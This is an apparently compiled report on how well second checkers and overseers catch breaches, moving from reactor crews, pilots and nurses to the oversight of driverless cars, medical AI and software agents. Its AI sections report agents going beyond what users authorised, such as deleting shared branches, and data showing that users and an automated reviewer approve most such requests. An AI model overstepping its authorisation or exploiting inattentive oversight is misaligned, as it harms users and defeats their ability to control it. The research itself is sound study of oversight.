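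The fractions 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 come from judgement, and so does the choice of level. To choose a level, an analyst considers whether the checks are close together in time and place, whether the tasks are related, and whether the people are similar. Choosing "high" instead of "low" makes the estimated joint failure rate more than eight times as large.

Two checkers who never meet can still miss the same breach, because some breaches are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that nobody misses 49 breaches in 50, but each checker has a 50% chance of missing the remaining one. Each checker then misses 1% of breaches overall. Both will miss the hard breach a quarter of the time, so together they miss 1 breach in 200, about the same as under high dependence. To lower that figure, one of them would need a method that made the hard breach easier to see, and keeping them apart would not help.

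### How often operators recover their errors

Park and colleagues counted how many of the errors in the Korean simulator data somebody later corrected. They treated every error as one opportunity for recovery:

| Kind of task | Crews, analogue rooms | Crews, digital rooms | Licensed operators alone, compact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 | 15 of 27 | 1 of 12 |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 | 0 of 1 | No errors |
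| Planning and directing the response | 23 of 83 | 40 of 146 | 1 of 6 |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 | 10 of 77 | 1 of 9 |

Overall, the crews corrected 31% of their errors in the analogue rooms and 26% in the digital ones. Some of the counts are too small to estimate a rate precisely. For example, two recoveries in eight errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in recovered actions from 9 in 20 to 10 in 77. Park and colleagues suggest that operators in digital rooms have the extra work of navigating screens. Operators may also find it hard to see which control a colleague at another workstation has just used, but everyone can call up readings or see them on the large shared display.

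The counts for crews combine self-checking with peer checking. Operators who worked alone recovered 1 of 12 information errors, compared with 15 of 27 for crews in digital rooms. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, and it suggests that colleagues help a good deal with misread or misreported information. But the solo operators also had an unfamiliar simulator and paper procedures. Crews in digital rooms did about as badly as solo operators at recovering action errors.

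Self-checking looks weak throughout. The licensed operators corrected 12 of their 52 errors on the simpler Rancor simulator, and 15 of 79 (19%) across both simulators. The students caught none of their 82 errors on the compact simulator. The Cause-Based Decision Tree, an established method of human reliability analysis, can divide an error probability by ten when people review their own work, which assumes they catch 90% of their mistakes. Park and colleagues conclude that such figures may need adjusting.

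People who corrected their errors did so in one of two ways. Some realised within seconds that they had made a mistake and looked again. Others noticed nothing wrong until a later step repeated the task or involved equipment the error had affected. All three recoveries on the compact simulator were of the second kind, so they depended more on how the procedure was written than on the operators' vigilance. Emergency procedures often repeat checks in this way, because crews first work through a short list of urgent actions and then return to some of the same items in the longer recovery procedure.

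### Four people at a dead panel

At 4:14 a.m. on 26 December 1985, the Rancho Seco nuclear plant near Sacramento lost power to the system that controlled its steam and feedwater valves. Many of the valves moved to half open, as designed, and the operators could no longer move them from the control room. The reactor shut down within seconds, but cold water kept entering the steam generators and steam kept escaping. The reactor coolant cooled by 180°F in 26 minutes, according to the NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco*, exceeding the limit of 100°F in an hour.

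The remedy was to turn on two switches in a cabinet next to the control room. A computer technician looked there first and reported that all four power supplies inside were dead, although electricity was still reaching the cabinet. This suggested that the problem was at the switches in between. Over the next 20 minutes, the shift supervisor, a senior operator and the shift technical advisor also inspected the power supplies. None of them recognised that the two clearly marked switches were off.

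The Los Angeles Times' *Operators Not Ready* says the four checked the panel "independently". They looked separately but had the same gaps in their knowledge. The NRC found that operators had not been trained for a total loss of power to this system, and that the plant's emergency procedures did not cover one. The cabinet had no simplified wiring diagram, though the cabinets of a similar system did.

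Suppose each of the four people had a 10% chance of overlooking the switches. If their errors were independent, all four would overlook them 1 time in 10,000. With high dependence between each person and the next, this would happen about 1 time in 60.

The fifth person to look was a more experienced supervisor who had been outside helping to shut the steam valves by hand. He saw that the switches were off, asked the technical advisor whether it was all right to turn them on, and restored control. He may have noticed the switches because he was more experienced, or because he had not been part of the earlier search.

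An instrument also misled the crew. A recorder in the control room showed main feedwater flowing at about 3 million pounds an hour when the flow had dropped to zero. The recorder depended on the power that had failed, and had stuck near the middle of its scale. A second operator who read it would have confirmed the first operator's mistake.

The technical advisor worked out that the vessel was too cold for its pressure, and later told investigators that "we were pretty deeply into thermal shock." But he did not recommend stopping the pumps feeding in cold water, because the operators had not asked for his advice. The operators were afraid that the pumps would not restart, and had decided to stop them only if a steam generator was about to overflow. Then they did not watch the water level closely enough, and water spilled into the steam pipes for about seven minutes. The NRC concluded that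 the vessel had not been in serious danger, since the coolant temperature would have had to drop rapidly by another 215°F at about the same pressure to put it at that risk.

### Two pilots in one cockpit

Airline pilots usually set the controls from memory in a fixed order, then read a checklist to confirm the most important ones. In August 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrongly set pressurisation control during their preflight procedure and again on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft kept flying on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

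Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how often such safeguards fail on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights and noted every departure from written procedure that he could see, however minor. He recorded 899, of which somebody caught 161, or 18%:

| What the pilots departed from | Departures | Caught |
|---|---|---|
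| Procedures for operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Checklist procedures | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring duties | 391 | 22 (6%) |

The monitoring failures included 113 required checks that a pilot skipped, and someone caught only one of these omissions. By contrast, pilots or others caught 32 of 62 mistakes in setting up the aircraft's systems. A skipped check is harder to catch because it leaves nothing to see, while a wrong setting stays on the panel.

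In 48 cases, pilots also turned two checks into one by skipping the first pass, which they were meant to do from memory, and setting each item as they read the checklist. In another 43 cases, a pilot answered before looking, without looking, or wrongly. One captain replied "On" when an air supply was off. Dismukes and Berman attribute some of these errors to "looking without seeing", the same effect of expectation that pilots had described to Degani and Wiener.

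Rank seems to have mattered as well. Monitoring captains caught 28% of first officers' deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12% of captains' deviations. The observations cannot show whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. Eleven landing approaches were unstable, meaning the aircraft's speed, path or configuration was outside the airline's criteria. In eight of them, the crew landed even though the aircraft was still unstable at the height where the rules required them to abandon the approach. No monitoring pilot on the 11 approaches said exactly what was wrong and by how much, though their airlines did not require it.

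The 18% figure understates how well a second pilot protects against serious errors. Berman's count included trivial lapses, and about 89% of lapses in a sample of 31 flights had no visible effect. A pilot who objected to every one would soon strain relations with the other pilot. Nobody checked Berman's counts, and he had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. Other researchers have reported higher rates, including 63% in a flight simulator. But crews caught so few skipped checks that an airline cannot assume one pilot will notice when the other has stopped checking.

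Some of the successes resembled those in the Korean simulators. One captain forgot to tune a navigation radio before briefing the approach. The crew found the mistake when they reached a later checklist item for confirming that the radios were tuned.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous medicine. A safe dose is a context-dependent limit because it can vary with the patient's weight, age and kidney function.

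Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, tested 43 pairs of nurses with simulated patients. They planted two errors. One was a vial of the wrong drug, which nurses could spot by reading the label. The other was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, which they could spot only by comparing the two. When one nurse was responsible for checking, 54% found the wrong vial and 9% found the wrong dose. When two nurses checked, all of them found the vial but only 33% found the dose. The second nurse appears to have helped with both errors, though with so few pairs the improvement on the dose could be due to chance.

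The benefit seems smaller on real wards. In *Administering Non-Restricted Medications in Hospital* (1992), Kruse and colleagues found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medication and 2.12 when two did. If the first nurse was equally accurate in both arrangements, the second caught 29% of the errors and missed 71%. That miss rate is worse than THERP's figure for high dependence. Perhaps each nurse also took slightly less care because the other was there.

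Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for most of the doses, but only about 1% of those were checked independently. In more than 90%, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose that did not require it. Nurses who choose to ask a colleague may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for, but those doses may also have differed in other ways.

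A systematic review, *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020), found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one. Few of the studies recorded whether the second check was independent, so their results give reason to doubt the usual practice but provide little evidence about independent verification.

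The checker's instructions also affect error detection. In *Checking It Twice*, a simulation study, White and colleagues (2010) gave nurses two versions of a chemotherapy checklist. Adding a specific instruction to check the patient's identification raised detection of wrong-patient errors by 65 percentage points. General reminders to check were less effective.

### What the second person should do differently

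In the earlier invented example, a thermometer that read 12 degrees too high gave the crew a margin of 70 when the vessel was really 50 over its pressure limit. What a second person can find depends on where that person starts:

| What the second person does | Can find a slip in the arithmetic | Can find a misread thermometer | Can find a faulty thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates from the written readings | Yes | No | No |
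| Reads the same instruments and calculates afresh | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads a different thermometer and calculates afresh | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last of these checks reveals the breach. A second check is therefore most valuable when it takes the condition from a different source. The two sources must not share any equipment, because a second display can share a sensor with the first or, like the recorder at Rancho Seco, a power supply. Even this check would miss an out-of-date curve if both people used the same copy, so the second person should look up the current one.

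The second person should also do a fresh calculation and write down the answer before seeing the first person's. Someone who has already heard "margin 70" will tend to find 70, as the pilots tended to find switches where they expected them. When the answers differ, the crew should treat the vessel as being over its limit until they know why. This rule leads to more false alarms. If each person raises a false alarm 1 time in 100, two independent people will raise one nearly 2 times in 100. That increase is acceptable when the crew can settle the matter just by looking at a third thermometer.

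Finally, a named person needs to be responsible for the check. In the laboratory study *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that participants checked an automatic system less when they knew somebody else was monitoring it too. Naming someone makes it harder to assume that a colleague has looked. At Rancho Seco, the supervisor could have told one operator to watch the steam generator level and speak up at 95%, the point at which the procedure called for action. The technical advisor needed a similar instruction to report any breach of the vessel's limits without waiting to be asked. Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines write down what the monitoring pilot must watch and when to challenge, and train first officers to do both, though they did not test whether this catches more errors.

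Independent verification takes people and time. Rancho Seco had 12 operators on shift that night, five more than required, and they still had not stopped all the cold water by hand when the power came back. Most plants could not independently repeat every reading in an emergency. They can reserve full verification for comparisons where a missed breach would do great harm, and for the rest have the procedure tell the crew to repeat the reading later. The repeat has to come soon enough to be useful, since Rancho Seco's coolant lost more than 100°F in the first seven minutes.

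## How well people notice when AI systems leave their permitted conditions

When a person oversees an AI system, the system usually acts or gives advice first, and the person then checks it. Many AI systems have context-dependent limits. A driverless taxi is allowed to use a freeway unless a road crew has closed it, and a programming assistant is allowed to delete a file if its user asked for that. These limits are seldom numbers, so the overseer can't calculate a margin the way a reactor crew can, and has to judge whether the system is still within the conditions it was built, tested or authorised for.

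| System | Condition that sets the limit | Who watches | What they can see | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver | Road, weather, traffic | The driver | The road and the dashboard | Seconds |
| Driverless taxi | Road, weather, traffic | Remote staff, when the car asks them | What the car sends, and its question | Seconds, with the car waiting in traffic |
| Medical AI | Patient, scanner, hospital | The clinician, and staff who track results | The scan, the patient's record, the AI's score | Minutes for a patient, weeks for a trend |
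| Software agent | Task, data, user's instructions | The user | The proposed command | As long as they like, but often seconds in practice |

Most studies measure how often people catch AI mistakes of any kind. Very few experiments test whether people notice when a change in conditions turns an acceptable action into a breach.

### Drivers and the operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. SAE International, an engineering body that defines terms for the car industry, counts weather, geography, time of day and road or traffic features among those conditions (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). A motorway that is inside the domain on a dry day can fall outside it in fog.

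Some automated cars require the driver to watch the road the whole time. Others let the driver read or look at a screen until the car requests a takeover, and experiments on these cars often start timing at that request. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, the request came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash scene that marked the limit of the conditions it could drive in. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 194 metres in that time. Drivers in the simulator study *Highly automated driving* had eight seconds.

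Experiments like these measure how drivers respond when the car detects that it has reached the edge of its operating domain and alerts them. They can't show whether drivers would have noticed without the alert.

In an older test-track experiment without an alert, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had people supervise a very reliable automated car for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a bag of rubbish that the automation did not react to. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the collisions. These drivers saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. The 28% is a collision rate, so it may include people who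 noticed that the car was not reacting but responded too late.

Seppelt and Lee (2007) came closer to testing a context-dependent limit in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*. In their simulator, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, stopped working properly when rain degraded its sensor or when traffic required harder braking than it could apply. Some drivers had a display that continuously showed the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it was closing. In heavy traffic, these drivers switched the system off before it reached its limit more often than drivers without the display, and when the limit was exceeded, they braked sooner and had no collisions. This is consistent with the case for drawing a moving limit beside the reading, though cruise control in 2007 was far simpler than today's driving systems.

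Recent work supports the general picture but doesn't measure how often people notice that a system has left its permitted conditions. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand and overestimated their own awareness. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers who had run into the system's limits trusted it less and monitored it better than those in a companion study who had not. That is encouraging for training, but it also means that drivers of more reliable cars get fewer of the experiences that keep them alert.

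Drivers sometimes knowingly use a system outside its permitted conditions. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, a 2023 interview study, found that some Tesla owners used the car's driver assistance on roads it was not designed for because they did not know the limits, while others trusted the system too much or wanted to see what it could do. An alert would help owners who did not know the limits, but it might do little for those who wanted to test the system.

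### A remote assistant and a school bus

A driverless taxi can request advice from a remote employee. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened when a taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, did so in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026.

In Texas, a driver may pass a school bus on such a road unless it has stopped and is displaying its stop signals. This bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

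The car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because the assistant answered a prompted check wrongly. The investigation has not yet established why the assistant gave that answer. The question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A question about the position of the stop arm would have been harder to answer without looking, which is also why pilots do better to read out a setting than to say "set".

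One wrong answer isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many such questions remote staff answer correctly. People at the scene also did badly. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo.

### The freeway closures in California

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (dates from Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). An officer had to swerve in front of that car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

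On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo pointed out that these incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states, its second such pause of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

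The first pause, in May, had followed similar incidents. In June the company reported in a recall filing that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars, changed the software and later resumed service. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite those corrections and an earlier restriction.

Waymo also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That claim and the DMV's finding can both be true. Very few miles involve closures, so a car that handles them badly can still have a low crash rate overall.

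People noticed some of these breaches. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car drove through a construction zone in May. He saw the signs, the lights and the police in the distance, and felt the car speed up before it eventually left the highway. Statements from the regulator and the company describe what the cars did, but include no figure for how often remote staff spot a closure the car has missed.

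The ban replaced a context-dependent limit with a fixed one. Before it, a Waymo could use any freeway that a crew had not closed, so the car had to recognise cones and signs that might have appeared an hour earlier. Now it may not use freeways at all. The company can enforce that with a map, but passengers also lose the use of open freeways. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, a condition that tests the cars but not the remote staff.

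Someone outside the car could also report that the condition has changed. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials electronically mark off an area and require the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The company must also answer the officials' calls within 30 seconds. Because officials report the closure themselves, nobody has to infer it from a camera image. But a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes, so the message could come too late for one already approaching the closure.

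### Medical AI outside the conditions of its tests

Developers test a medical AI system on particular patients and equipment, and it may do worse on others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews what it flags, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a decline in performance over time. The doctor has the scan and the program's score, but the score doesn't show whether the program was tested on a similar scanner.

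The drop in performance can be large. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a program on X-rays from two American institutions. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the program scored the patient with pneumonia higher about 93% of the time on new X-rays from those institutions and about 82% on X-rays from elsewhere.

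Even a program that performs equally well everywhere can mislead a doctor who moves it to a new setting. In an invented example, a program flags 90% of scans with bleeding and wrongly flags 10% of scans without it. Its flags are correct 69% of the time in an emergency department where 20% of scanned patients are bleeding, but only 8% of the time in a clinic where 1% are. The flag looks the same in both places, so a doctor has to know the setting to judge how far to trust it.

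Experiments on clinicians have mostly tested wrong advice in general, rather than advice from systems outside their permitted conditions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases with advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, even though they had taken the course and were free to ignore the advice.

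Specialists do not seem immune either. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong:

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
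| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group had only five people, and they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The right-hand column only approximates a detection rate, because some of those mammograms may have been hard to grade even without any advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, using an AI whose errors depended on the patient's characteristics. One version was biased towards pneumonia when the patient was 80 or older, and another towards heart failure when the patient had a high body mass index. Clinicians could see each patient's age and weight, so they had the information to recognise where the advice was unreliable.

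Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a biased version of the AI lowered that by about 11 percentage points, while advice from a normal version raised it by about 3. The researchers also tried explaining the AI's answer by highlighting the part of the X-ray it was based on. With a biased version, the highlighted area was sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis, which might have helped clinicians notice the error, but the explanations made no significant difference.

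Even in this experiment, nobody told the clinicians that the AI was unreliable for patients over 80, so they had to discover this from a few cases. None of the three experiments measured how often clinicians notice a patient or scanner outside a system's validated range when they have been told what that range is. The results are a reason to doubt that clinicians would catch errors outside the range by judgement alone, but clinicians who knew the limit might do much better, particularly if the screen displayed it. The patient's age and the make of scanner are usually stored with the image, so software could check them against the limit.

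Hospital staff have noticed a change in conditions from its effects on an AI system's output. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a program at the University of Michigan Hospital that warned of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the program was producing spurious alerts. Too many alerts are hard to miss, but staff would have had much less to notice if the new patients had led the program to give too few.

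Checking every output also takes more time than many overseers have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to read every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many marking errors participants caught.

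### Software agents that ask for permission

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for approval before taking an action that could do harm. Whether the user should approve often depends on what they originally wanted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the AI company's records. A user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Deleting a branch and cancelling a job are routine actions, but these were breaches because they went beyond what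 the user had authorised.

That account reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither number measures how often users miss dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous, and the user refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all five dangerous requests or none.

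Anthropic measured how often people miss dangerous requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

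The decline fits the laboratory findings on rare signals and long periods of monitoring. But the testers had no real project at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic reviewer that it was about to make the default. It published no false-alarm rate for the testers, but users refuse only 3% of requests in ordinary work, so false alarms are probably uncommon there. The experiment is strong evidence that people stop reading requests. Because the planted command was dangerous in any context, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would recognise a breach that depended on the task.

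The automatic reviewer, a separate AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A company might hope to catch the rest by having a person review them too, but Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands the machine blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. Adding a tester's decision to the machine's would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

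Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The reviewer may not have caused this difference, because users mostly chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

### What users say about their own checking

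For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

The respondents understood that permission depends on context. About two-thirds were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task, and 82% were more willing to allow one in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. But as at Longford, people who know a general principle may not apply it in time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a fast agent.

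People who check one kind of output carefully may hardly look at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did the same. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so code review would not reveal it.

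In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of security incidents or other worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after adjusting for how much each developer used agents. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, so it doesn't establish that warnings make people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that knowing about the danger is enough to make people review actions closely.

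Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to allow several kinds of risky action, but they may just be more careful people. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither measured how many forbidden actions participants allowed.

### The closest test of a context-dependent limit

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested actions that were acceptable or not depending on the task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. For example, paying for the requested ride to the airport was necessary, but paying $25 for an airport lounge pass was not.

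One group approved or refused each action, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They refused 59.6% of the actions that went too far (the detection rate) and 5.9% of the necessary ones (the false-alarm rate).

Those figures correspond to a sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) of about 1.8, close to the 2 of the operator in the earlier invented example. The participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, but were biased towards approval. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have let through about 18% of the excessive actions instead of 40%, but would also have refused about 18% of the necessary ones. This calculation is rough because it pools different people and actions.

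A second group had help from an AI model, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went outside the task. Participants still approved 46% of the seven, about as many as the group without help. Rarity can't explain these approvals, since breaches made up seven of the ten requests each participant saw.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That put the decision off until the assistant made its request, and they then usually said yes:

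| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
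| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The airport call did not raise the same kind of worry as the others, and people may have welcomed it. Some users may also have approved the insurance or the lounge pass deliberately, since they are entitled to accept extras nobody asked for. The experiment therefore overstates how often people failed to notice. It also can't explain why the group with rules approved more, and that group was asked to approve only actions their rules had not already settled.

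Before the simulated day began, participants judged examples of the actions they would later see. In the group with rules, they then approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said the assistant should never take. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. For private data, such a rule would have blocked every excessive action in the experiment without blocking any necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

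Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and supervised one short scripted day in which more than a third of the actions exceeded the AI's limits. On a real computer, where such actions are much rarer and requests continue for months, people might do worse. But they might also be more careful when their own bank account is involved.

Automatic reviewers also have difficulty with this kind of limit. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave its reviewer 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. The reviewer let through 17% of them, and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it.

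## Which findings apply to the oversight of AI systems

People who oversee AI systems miss breaches for some of the same reasons that pilots and reactor crews do. Breaches are rare, requests become routine, and people expect the machine to be right. The same remedies may not work, however. A procedure step that requires a pressure reading works partly because the limit is a number and a gauge shows the pressure, but someone overseeing an AI system may have neither a numerical limit nor a gauge.

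### Two positions

Many psychologists and engineers regard overseeing AI as a monitoring task like any other. Gaube and colleagues describe an overseer who collects cues until there is enough evidence to step in, as in signal detection theory. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice and correctly interpret them. One cue they list is a mismatch between the conditions a system was trained for and its current conditions, which amounts to a breach of a context-dependent limit. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still help. A reactor crew needs the same things, so on this view designers of AI oversight can start from decades of research on control rooms and cockpits.

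*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the signal detection concepts of sensitivity and criterion to an overseer's judgements of AI outputs, and counts unfairness as a fault. To detect unfairness, an overseer first needs a standard of fairness. For example, a hiring program that shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women breaches a standard of equal shortlisting rates, but it might still treat equally qualified applicants alike. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time can't see the difference in rates, because it appears only in the totals. Gaube and colleagues therefore want other staff to watch trends over days or weeks.

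Their framework rests on argument and earlier research. They tried out a planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It showed that some responsibilities were unclear, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies require. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can evade a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Stricter rules depend on officials being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green finds little evidence that they can. For example, police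 in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which raised detention rates.

Green also warns that oversight rules can make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto junior staff. Green proposes instead that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

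This is a strong case against assuming that oversight works, but it does not show that oversight always fails. A judge at a bail hearing cannot see whether the defendant will later return to court, and so has no direct cue that the algorithm is wrong, whereas an overseer can look up whether a recipient is on an approved list. Green also cites a more encouraging example from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). A technical fault had given child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores, and they were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. The staff also had details from the call reporting the family, so they did not depend on the score alone.

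Later writers have mostly accepted Green's evidence and looked for ways to allow for it. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that institutions should plan for fallible overseers, much as democracies plan for fallible officials. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, agree that oversight can create an illusion of control, and accept that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time. The remaining dispute is largely about how much proof an organisation should need before it relies on oversight.

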